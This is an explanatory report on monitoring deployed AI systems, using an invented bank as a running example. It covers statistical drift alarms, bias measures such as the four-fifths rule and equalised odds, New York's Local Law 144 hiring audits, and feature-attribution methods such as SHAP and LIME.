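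The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, whether the bank checks for a month or for ten years. An alarm is false if the running risk has never exceeded *R*₀ + *ε*. In that case, an alarm can occur only if *U*₀ is below the true nominal risk or *Lₜ* is above the true running risk in at least one week. Each of these has a probability of at most 2.5 per cent, so the probability that either happens is at most 5 per cent. This holds however the inputs have changed, and whether or not the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed too.

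Under one simple way of calculating an anytime-valid lower bound, the bank raises an alarm when the number of errors found exceeds 9.1 plus 10.27 per cent of the conversations read. Suppose the agent's error rate is 12 per cent from the first week. After 500 conversations, reviewers would have found about 60 errors, just under the limit of 60.4. After 600, they would have found about 72, above the limit of 70.7, so the alarm would typically come in week six. The lower end of an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval would have passed 8.5 per cent in week four. The bank waits about two weeks longer so that it can check every week without accumulating false alarms.

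The guarantee limits only false alarms. If the error rate rose from 5 to 7 per cent and stayed there, the bank would have no grounds for an alarm, because it chose to tolerate a rise that large. A rise to 8 per cent would exceed the tolerance, but an alarm would still be very unlikely, because the lower bound has to exceed 8.5 per cent. If the rate settled at 9 per cent, collecting enough evidence could take years at 100 conversations a week.

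The same method works for the credit model, since Podkopaev and Ramdas allow labels to arrive late, but an alarm in January would concern loans the bank granted a year earlier.

### Adding unlabelled data

This method depends on human labels, which are scarce. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed by using prediction-powered inference, the technique described earlier for correcting an automatic grader with a small set of human labels. In each period, a second model, such as an LLM judge, provides provisional labels, and the bank calculates a corrected error rate as before, giving the judge a weight *w*. The bank must choose *w* using only earlier periods, so that the estimate stays correct on average. It then averages the estimates over time and applies the same alarm rule,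 with the same kind of guarantee. A good judge makes each estimate less variable, which raises the lower bound and triggers the alarm sooner.

A bad judge can delay the alarm. Human labels give an error rate between 0 and 1, but the corrected estimate can fall between −*w* and 1 + *w*. The bound has to allow for this wider range, so the judge helps only if it reduces the variation enough to compensate.

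Zhang and colleagues tested the method on systems whose performance they made worse, either gradually or suddenly. At each step, the monitor received one case with a true label and 15 without. In the first experiment, they added increasing noise to the pictures given to an image classifier, and a larger classifier provided the provisional labels. In the second, a small language model answered questions from collections covering medicine, common sense and other subjects, and another language model judged the answers. The questions became harder from step 200.

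| Experiment | Step at which the true running risk passed the limit | Average alarm with true labels only | Average alarm with the second model's labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 600 | About 800 | About 760 |
| Language model answering questions | 280 | About 530 | About 500 |

Adding the judge shortened the delay in the second experiment from about 250 steps to 220. A better judge led to earlier alarms. With a small open model as judge and a weight that adapted to past data, the alarm came at step 509 on average, and with GPT-4.1 it came at step 450. In runs without a harmful change, the false alarm rate stayed below its target of 15 per cent.

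These are modest gains, and the conditions were favourable in some ways. The main experiments allowed a false alarm probability of up to 25 per cent, far more than most organisations would accept, and a stricter limit would lengthen all the delays. The questions also had known answers, whereas a judge of the bank's conversations must decide whether a reply was misleading or incomplete. But the judges were much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a better judge shortens the delay.

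*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents GLIDE, a software library that includes a monitor of this kind. An organisation supplies batches with a few human labels and many automatic ones, and the software raises an alarm when the lower bound passes a fixed threshold. GLIDE's guarantee is approximate because it relies on each batch having enough human labels for its estimate to follow a bell curve. The bank's 100 weekly labels would contain about five errors, so the approximation would be rough. The bound Zhang and colleagues use is valid even with one label per batch.

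### Monitoring without labels

Some methods need no current labels. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan (2024) use a second model to predict where the first will go wrong. They train this error estimator on old cases with known outcomes, then choose the cut-off that best separates cases with large errors from the rest. The monitor tracks the share of new cases whose predicted error is above the cut-off and raises an alarm when that share has risen significantly.

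The estimator can be quite inaccurate and still work, because it only has to rank most bad predictions above most good ones. But the false-alarm guarantee assumes that, on average over time, good predictions that the estimator wrongly flags do not become more common than they were in the old data. The bank cannot check this assumption without labels, which it lacks.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets. It detected 83 per cent of the harmful shifts, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false. They then trained models to predict income from US census data for one state in 2014, and applied them to other states and later years. Under these natural shifts, about 2 per cent of alarms were false, but the method detected only 48 per cent of the harmful shifts. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 1 per cent of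 them.

Other methods that don't use labels monitor inputs, outputs or the data supply. An alarm from one of them is evidence of worse performance only if that method's own assumption holds.

| What the monitor watches | Assumption needed | How it could mislead the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, using PSI or a two-sample test | Bigger changes in inputs bring more errors | Applications stay the same while a recession makes borrowers default more often |
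| Outputs, such as the average credit score | The true mix of good and bad borrowers has stayed the same | Scores fall because applicants really are riskier, and the model is right |
| Missing or late data | Faults in the data supply cause most of the errors | All the data arrive on time, but borrowers behave differently |
| Predicted errors | The estimator does not wrongly flag good predictions more often than before | The model starts making a kind of error that was absent from the old data |

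In the image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a monitor that used no labels after release never raised an alarm during the test. Labels for even a few randomly chosen cases would let the bank measure errors and drop the assumptions in the table.

### Sudden changes and biased samples

A running average responds slowly to sudden change. Suppose the bank's agent has worked well for 50 weeks, with a 5 per cent error rate, and a supplier's silent update then raises the rate to 12 per cent. The average since release would take another 50 weeks to reach 8.5 per cent, and the lower bound would take even longer to pass that level. Zhang and colleagues say they are looking for persistent degradation, but a good past record does not help customers who are getting wrong answers now.

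In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) test the current error rate instead of the average and treat monitoring as a series of bets. The bank starts with an imaginary fortune of 1 and repeatedly bets that the agent's error rate is above 8.5 per cent. If it stakes half of its fortune each time, a wrong answer increases the fortune by 45.75 per cent and a right answer reduces it by 4.25 per cent. The expected gain is zero if the true error rate is exactly 8.5 per cent and negative if it is lower. In either case, the chance that the fortune ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the alarm is set to go off at 20, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 per cent, however long the betting lasts.

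A single series of such bets would have almost nothing left to bet if the agent got worse after 50 good weeks. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at regular intervals and raising an alarm when any test reaches its threshold. If the bank starts a test every week and sets the threshold at a fortune of 100, the time to a false alarm is at least 100 weeks on average. If the error rate jumped to 12 per cent, the newest test would typically reach 100 after about 660 conversations, or seven weeks. This method detects deterioration sooner than a single series would, but it will eventually raise false alarms.

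*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) describes a method that calculates one set of bounds on the error rate forwards from the start of the data and another backwards from the present. The method raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap. A larger increase in errors triggers the alarm sooner.

None of these methods can correct a biased sample of labels. Suppose the bank's reviewers skip the 10 per cent of the agent's conversations that are in languages they cannot read. If the error rate in those conversations rises from 5 to 40 per cent, the overall rate rises to 8.5 per cent, but the reviewers still find 5 per cent. The credit model has a similar problem because the bank sees repayments only from applicants it accepted. If the bank relaxes its cut-off and lends to riskier people, the observed default rate will rise even though the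 model is as good as before.

### Deterioration in hospital systems

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence from deployed systems. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm called Care Assessment Needs to estimate which of more than 5 million veterans will be hospitalised or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the version introduced in 2019 to records from 2016 to 2020 and compared its scores with what happened to the patients.

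Among veterans whom the algorithm placed in the top tenth for risk, the share who were hospitalised or died fell from 18.3 to 14.3 per cent. The number of false positives rose by about 18,000. Performance did not deteriorate significantly before 2019, and most of the decline came with the COVID-19 pandemic. Yet overall accuracy in the published figures was 89.87 per cent in both the first and the last year, so a monitor that tracked accuracy would have raised no alarm.

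The proportion of flags that were correct appears to have fallen almost entirely because a smaller share of veterans were hospitalised or died. That share fell from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent, while the algorithm still flagged the tenth of veterans it ranked as highest risk. If it had continued to find about 48 per cent of the cases, the proportion of correct flags would still have fallen to 14.4 per cent, so its ranking of patients seems to have hardly worsened. This may explain why the drift persisted when Kolla and colleagues removed the inputs that had changed most and retrained the algorithm. However, they found that its predicted probabilities had become less accurate for the patients at highest risk.

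*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, using two kinds of measure, AUROC and calibration. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the condition above one who does not. Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. One measure of calibration is the calibration slope, which is ideally 1 and falls below 1 when predictions become too extreme.

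One of the systems predicted which hospital patients would soon need intensive care. In its first six months of use, its AUROC was 0.81, almost the same as the 0.82 measured before release, but its calibration slope had already fallen from 1.01 to 0.88. Later the slope fell to 0.71 and the AUROC to 0.78. Calibration matters for any system that acts when a predicted probability crosses a cut-off, as the bank's credit model does. If the model ranks borrowers correctly but underestimates everyone's chance of default, the bank will lend to too many people who cannot repay. In contrast, the AUROC of a system that used medical scans fell a lot while its calibration worsened less, so the bank should track both.

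Outcomes took between one day and eight weeks to arrive, depending on the system. Missing inputs and late data were visible immediately, and they increased before or alongside the loss of calibration. Kopanitsa proposes using them as early warnings. The study covered only four systems and included no experiment, so it cannot establish that these data problems caused the loss of calibration.

### What caused the alarm?

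When an alarm shows that a measurement has changed, someone still has to find out why. In April 2020 the University of Michigan switched off the alerts from a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, after nurses reported that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, point out that the model may have performed poorly on COVID-19 patients. But patients were also much sicker than usual, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, even if there were more than the staff could handle.

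The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 algorithms that its radiology department developed. Charts in *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) show that weekly use of two of them suddenly dropped to zero. In one case, staff had renamed a type of scan, so the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. In the other, a change to the technical infrastructure had cut the algorithm off, and the clinic retired it because another model could do the job. A third chart shows a sudden jump in the number of results that radiologists had accepted or rejected, which happened because a new user had been clicking on the output of the wrong algorithm. The charts gave an early warning each time, but staff found the causes by talking to the people involved, and retraining the models would have fixed none of them.

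## How is bias detected and measured in a system in use?

The monitors described so far track one figure for the whole system, so the bank also needs to compare groups. It can do this in several ways, and the same decisions can be fair by one measure and biased by another.

### Five measures and one month of loans

Suppose a bank has 8,000 loan applicants in one month, each belonging to group A or group B. Call applicants creditworthy if they would repay the loan, and assume for now that the bank can tell which ones would.

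| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Creditworthy applicants | 3,600 (60%) | 900 (45%) |
| Creditworthy applicants approved | 2,700 | 675 |
| Other applicants approved | 300 | 85 |
| All approved applicants | 3,000 (50%) | 760 (38%) |

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group:

impact ratio = P(approved, given group B) / P(approved, given group A) = 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76.

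The bank's ratio is below 0.8, which is evidence of possible discrimination under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment regulation. The bank also fails demographic parity, a stricter standard that requires equal selection rates, and so a ratio of 1.

Equal opportunity compares only the creditworthy applicants:

P(approved, given creditworthy and group A) = P(approved, given creditworthy and group B).

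The bank approved 2,700 of 3,600 applicants in group A and 675 of 900 in group B, which is 75 per cent of each group. By this measure, it treats the groups equally.

Equalised odds also requires equal approval rates for applicants who are not creditworthy. The bank approved 300 of these 2,400 applicants in group A (12.5 per cent) and 85 of 1,100 in group B (7.7 per cent), so its decisions do not meet this condition.

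As a fairness measure, calibration has to hold within each group. If the score *s* is the estimated probability of repayment, this means:

P(creditworthy, given score *s* and group A) = P(creditworthy, given score *s* and group B) = *s*, for every *s*.

The table has no scores, so it allows only a coarser check of calibration. Of the approved applicants, 90.0 per cent in group A and 88.8 per cent in group B were creditworthy, so approval means nearly the same thing in both groups. Calibration alone gives weak protection against bias. If the bank gave everyone in group B a score of 45 per cent, the scores would be perfectly calibrated for that group, but a cut-off of 50 per cent would refuse all 2,000 people, including the 900 who would have repaid.

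### Why the measures conflict

The share of creditworthy people in a group is its base rate, *p*. If the bank approves a share *t* of the creditworthy applicants and a share *f* of the others, the group's selection rate is

*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Under equalised odds, *t* and *f* are the same in both groups. The gap between the selection rates is then (*p*A − *p*B)(*t* − *f*), which is zero only if the base rates are equal or the model approves good and bad risks equally often. A useful model therefore cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds when base rates differ. Even a perfectly accurate model would fail the four-fifths rule here, because it would approve 60 per cent of group A and 45 per cent of group B, an impact ratio of 0.75.

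In 2016 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan proved that calibration conflicts with a version of equalised odds for scores. In their version, creditworthy applicants have the same average score, *a*, in both groups, and the others have the same average score, *b*. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

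*p* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and therefore *p*/(1 − *p*) = *b*/(1 − *a*).

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a related result for yes-or-no decisions in 2017. If *v* is the share of approved applicants who are creditworthy, then

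*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*.

If *t* is 75 per cent and *v* is 90 per cent in both groups, *f* has to be 12.5 per cent in group A and 6.8 per cent in group B. The bank's actual figures are 12.5 and 7.7 per cent, so most of its failure on equalised odds follows from the base rates. The bank could remove the gap by approving about 53 more people in group B who will not repay. This would raise the impact ratio to 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule, but only 83 per cent of group B's approved borrowers would be creditworthy.

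These theorems concern exact equality. When base rates are close, all the gaps can be small, and the theorems do not justify a system that does badly on every measure. They also do not show that the base rates themselves are fair. If the bank's staff reschedule debts more readily for struggling borrowers in group A, fewer of those borrowers will default, and the group will look more creditworthy than it is.

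### Outcomes the bank never sees

In practice, the bank cannot calculate the 75 per cent on which equal opportunity depends, because it never sees whether refused applicants would have repaid. In group B it eventually learns that 675 of the people it approved were creditworthy, but it refused 1,240 others. The share of the group's creditworthy applicants that it approved could be anywhere from about 35 per cent, if all of those refused would have repaid, to 100 per cent, if none would have.

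The bank could find out by lending to some applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose it picks 200 of the 1,240 at random and 36 repay. The 95 per cent interval for the share of refused applicants who are creditworthy is about 13 to 23 per cent, which implies an approval rate for creditworthy applicants of between 70 and 81 per cent. However, the other 164 loans would go bad, harming those borrowers as well as the bank. Smaller loans would cost less but might not show who could repay a large one. A credit bureau may know whether refused applicants repaid a loan from another lender, but that lender may have picked the safest of them.

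### Unrecorded groups, small groups and many groups

Every measure also depends on knowing who belongs to which group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, a study of bias audits of hiring tools, calculated how far missing records could move an impact ratio. If *x* people have no recorded group, the extreme cases are that all of them belong to the group in question and that the system either refused or selected every one:

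selected / (applicants + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applicants + *x*).

If another 500 applicants to the bank had left the question blank, group B's selection rate could be anywhere from 30.4 to 50.4 per cent, and its impact ratio from 0.61 to 1.01. By this calculation, 70 per cent of the impact ratios in audits that disclosed how many records were missing could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing people had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

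An organisation can instead guess people's groups from their names or addresses, but wrong guesses tend to hide a disparity. If the bank wrongly assigned a random 10 per cent of each group to the other, group B's apparent selection rate would rise to 41.0 per cent and group A's would fall to 49.6 per cent. The impact ratio would be 0.83 instead of 0.76, so the bank would seem to pass.

Small groups give wide intervals. Even with 2,000 applicants in group B, the 95 per cent interval for the bank's impact ratio runs from about 0.71 to 0.81, so the bank can be almost certain that the selection rates differ, but not that the ratio is below 0.8. If group B had only 50 applicants and 19 were approved, the ratio would still be 0.76, but the interval would run from 0.53 to 1.08.

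Dividing customers more finely creates smaller groups and more comparisons. Two sexes, five age bands and four regions make 40 subgroups. If the bank tests each one at the 5 per cent level, it should expect two false alarms even when it treats everyone alike. Checking one figure repeatedly over time causes the same problem. A common remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, ranks the results from strongest to weakest and sets a stricter standard, so that on average no more than 5 per cent of the findings it keeps are false.

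### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study of real hiring decisions, shows how much the level of detail matters when measuring bias. It uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company whose models score applicants on how they play a set of online games and then recommend them or not.

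Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of applications from White applicants and 52.5 per cent of those from Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 17.6 per cent of positions, or 10.6 per cent after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. For Hispanic applicants, the correction reduced the share from 6.1 to 0.8 per cent.

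The affected positions received about 26 per cent of all applications from Black applicants and 15 per cent of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended these applicants at the rate of the most-selected group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward. Bana explained to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that a model might select too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, and the averages would look balanced.

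The games did not ask about race, and pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from each model before using it. Neither precaution was enough to prevent adverse impact among real applicants. The study is limited because about 60 per cent of applicants had no recorded race, and many applied from outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule does not apply. Bommasani and colleagues also did not examine whether the games predict success at work so, like the bank, they could measure selection rates but not whether the models treated equally capable people equally.

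### Changing only the name

Testers can check a language model for bias more directly by giving it the same text twice, changing only a name, pronoun or other detail that signals a person's group, and comparing the answers. Since everything else is identical, a consistent difference must come from that detail.

Suppose the bank tests how its customer-service agent handles 1,000 requests for a refund of a fee, each sent once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. The agent grants both versions of 600 requests and neither version of 340. It grants 40 only under the group A name and 20 only under the group B name, so the refund rates are 64 and 62 per cent. A paired test counts only the 60 requests with different answers. The agent's ordinary randomness also produces different answers, but without bias these should favour each name about equally often. A split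 as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. With two separate samples of 1,000 requests, the same 2-point gap would be well within the margin of error of about 4 points.

The rest of the prompt can change the result of a bias test. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had several language models screen job applicants whose details signalled different races and sexes. In simple tests, an instruction to avoid discrimination removed the bias. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, favouring Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The models are now old, but the experiment shows why the bank should run name-swap tests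 with its full system prompt and look for bias in both directions.

Testers usually try many names for each group, because a single name can also suggest age or social class. If an LLM judge grades the replies, testers should remove the names before grading so that the judge's bias does not affect the result. Testers must also choose which tasks to test. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent audits concentrate on consequential decisions such as hiring and child protection, and samples everyday activities instead. At the bank, the agent might grant refunds equally but explain the rules less fully to some customers.

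A name-swap test cannot find every kind of bias. An agent could treat all names alike and still misunderstand customers who write in dialect. The test also cannot be used on the credit model, which never receives a name. If that model disadvantages group B, it does so through inputs such as income or postcode, so the bank has to compare real outcomes between groups.

### New York's mandatory audits

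New York City has tried to make bias measurement compulsory through Local Law 144, which its council passed in 2021 and which took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to choose candidates for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The city can fine violators up to $1,500 per violation per day.

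The law does not define a failing audit result. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that it also imposes no duty on an employer whose audit reveals a disparity. The law leaves auditors a lot of freedom too. They may examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. They worked for Holistic AI, which carries out such audits. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio (the women's rate divided by the men's) is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20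 scorers, and 18 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11.

Few employers published anything. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation, searched for 18 months and found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. But a missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law, an uncertainty that gives *Null Compliance* its name. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

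The published audits are hard to interpret. The 13 reports collected for *Null Compliance* contained 386 impact ratios, 96 per cent of them above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of their audits. These findings are compatible because the 13 reports averaged about thirty ratios each, and one low value among that many is common. Employers with poor results may also have been less willing to publish, so neither figure measures how biased hiring tools are in general.

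Gerchick and colleagues also found faults in the data. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in 62 per cent, the researchers could not tell which job the employer used the tool for. Auditors may combine data from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance does not distinguish pooled ratios from ratios for single positions, a difference on which their own results depend. Auditors may use invented test data when real data are insufficient, but one audit used scores from a random-number generator, so its results provided no information about the tool.

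In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, found one case of non-compliance in its review of 32 companies' published audits. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75 per cent never reached the department.

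The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, describes a department with a new commissioner, more money, more staff and a new data analysis division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. The firm expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The city's rules take their racial and sex categories from a report that large companies file each year with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted to stop requiring that report, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The city may therefore have to define the categories itself.

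### Where the four-fifths rule comes from

The rule grew out of a dispute about what counts as discrimination. Duke Power, an American electricity company, required employees to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both excluded more Black people than White people. Lower courts found that the company had not intended to discriminate, but in 1971 the Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power* that the requirements were still unlawful. Lawyers call this kind of harm disparate impact.

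In 1978 four federal agencies issued guidelines on hiring tests that included the four-fifths rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate "will generally be regarded" as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant. The EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Employers could still defend a test that fell below the threshold by showing that it was related to the job.

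The ratio ignores sample size and does not show why selection rates differ or whether the people refused were as well qualified as those selected. It also depends on which outcome the tester counts. If a lender approves 96 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another, the ratio is 0.94, yet the second group is refused two and a half times as often. If an employer hires 2.0 per cent of one group and 1.5 per cent of another, the ratio is 0.75, although the gap is half a percentage point. Andrews reports in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that software for checking AI systems now applies the rule outside hiring and outside the United States.

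The US government now opposes the 1978 guidelines. In June 2026 the Justice Department published an Office of Legal Counsel opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that employers can still lose a disparate impact case because the opinion does not have the force of law.

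### Should the law set one threshold?

A single threshold for the impact ratio is easier to enforce because anyone with the decisions and the group records can calculate the ratio, without waiting a year for outcomes or guessing what refused applicants would have done. Measures of bias conflict, and a fixed threshold stops companies from choosing whichever one makes them look best. New York's experience suggests that publishing ratios achieves little when a bad ratio has no consequences. In the Duke Power case, a search for bad intentions had found nothing, which shows why regulators look at results.

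The main objection is that organisations will aim for the number. The bank could raise its impact ratio to exactly 0.80 by approving 40 more applicants from group B. If it chose people who could not repay, it would satisfy the rule and leave them in debt. The Office of Legal Counsel similarly objects on constitutional grounds that fear of liability pushes employers to decide by race. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself discrimination.

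A system can also pass a threshold and still deserve scrutiny. The models in the study by Bommasani and colleagues passed when all positions were pooled, and a lender could meet the four-fifths rule while refusing creditworthy people in one group far more often than in another. Changing the threshold would not solve either problem.

These objections apply much more to a threshold used as a pass mark than to one that triggers an investigation. The bank's ratio of 0.76 would be a good reason to lend to a random sample of refused applicants and examine which inputs lower group B's scores. If the bank then found that it approves 75 per cent of creditworthy applicants in both groups, it would have a reasonable defence. A regulator that took the ratio as proof of discrimination or fairness would punish this bank for a difference in base rates, and would never ask for the same evidence from a bank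 with a ratio of 0.81.

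## What can be measured when a system's reasoning is hidden?

A bank that finds an impact ratio of 0.76 will want to know which inputs lower group B's scores. Secrecy, complexity and missing records can each stop it from finding out.

Secrecy can keep an auditor from knowing what the system consists of. The supplier of the bank's language model may not disclose its training data or announce every change, so the auditor cannot tell whether last year's test results apply to the current version. Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents among the obstacles to monitoring.

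Complexity prevents an auditor from establishing why the system produced an output. For example, a bank can show an auditor every number in its own credit model. If the model adds up the results of 500 decision trees, the auditor can follow the arithmetic for one application from start to finish and still have no useful explanation of why the applicant was refused.

An auditor cannot establish what happened in a particular case if the records are missing. If a customer complains about the agent's advice and nobody stored the documents the agent had looked up, the auditor cannot settle the complaint, even if the model is simple and fully public.

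Explanation methods deal only with reasoning that is hidden by a model's complexity. Most of those used for credit models are feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to a model's output. The two most common are SHAP and LIME.

### A Shapley value for one refusal

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the amount they add to the total when members join one at a time, averaged over every possible joining order.

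Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 12 per cent, and the model uses only income and existing debts. The average estimate for all applicants is 6 per cent. One applicant has a low income and large debts, and the model estimates her probability at 19 per cent. To find the effect of her income alone, the software keeps her income, fills in debts from many other applicants and averages the model's estimates, which gives 9 per cent. Keeping her debts and filling in other people's incomes gives 10 per cent.

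| Order | Added by income | Added by debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income first (6 → 9 → 19) | 3 points | 10 points |
| Debts first (6 → 10 → 19) | 9 points | 4 points |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 6 points | 7 points |

The two values add up to 13 points, the gap between her estimate and the average. Each input adds more when it comes second because the model treats low income and large debts together as much worse than either alone. SHAP splits this joint effect equally between the two inputs.

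With *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where *S* runs over every set of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the average estimate when the software keeps only the applicant's values for that set. Twenty inputs have more than a million such sets, so for many kinds of model the software works from a sample of them.

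### How LIME explains one case

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model around one case. The software makes thousands of slightly altered copies of the application, obtains the credit model's estimate for each, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then finds the straight-line formula *g* that best matches the credit model *f* on these copies, by minimising

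Σ *w*(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²,

where *z* is an altered copy and *w*(*z*) its weight. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. They might show that, for applicants like this one, each extra £1,000 of debt adds about 1 percentage point to the estimate.

LIME's explanation depends on how close its altered copies are to the applicant's real data. Suppose the model's estimate jumps when debt repayments exceed 40 per cent of income, and the applicant's repayments take 50 per cent. If LIME uses copies between 45 and 55 per cent, debt never changes the estimate and its coefficient is zero. If it uses copies between 20 and 80 per cent, debt appears to matter a lot.

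SHAP would also give debt a large share here, because it compares the applicant with everybody else. The two methods measure different things, so a bank that reports "the reasons" for a refusal has to decide which it means.

### Measuring the quality of an explanation

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the model's behaviour. For LIME, a tester can make new altered copies of the input and measure how far the straight-line formula's estimates are from the model's outputs. For a ranking of inputs, the tester can remove the highest-ranked ones, retrain the model and see how much worse it gets. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people often use explanations without access to the model, which rules out retraining. The true importance of each input is also usually unknown.

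Stability means that nearly identical cases get similar explanations. If the bank runs LIME twice on one application, or raises the applicant's income by £10, the main reasons should not change.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists and used their answers to develop six measures of agreement between two explanation methods. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations have in common. If SHAP ranks the bank's top three inputs as debts, income and missed payments, and LIME ranks them as debts, missed payments and age of account, two of the three match and feature agreement is 0.67. Only debts has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.33. Another measure also requires a shared input to push the decision in the same direction in both explanations. One interviewee had seen a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted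 towards the refusal under one method and against the refusal under another.

Agreement between methods is the easiest of these qualities to measure but the weakest evidence, because two methods that share a faulty assumption can give the same wrong answer.

### How often do explanations disagree?

Of the 25 data scientists, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. One covered 1,000 German loan applicants, and another came from COMPAS, a system that US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders in several cases. Disagreement was generally stronger for the German loan data, which has 20 inputs, compared with seven in the COMPAS data. On images, however, LIME and a version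 of SHAP agreed closely.

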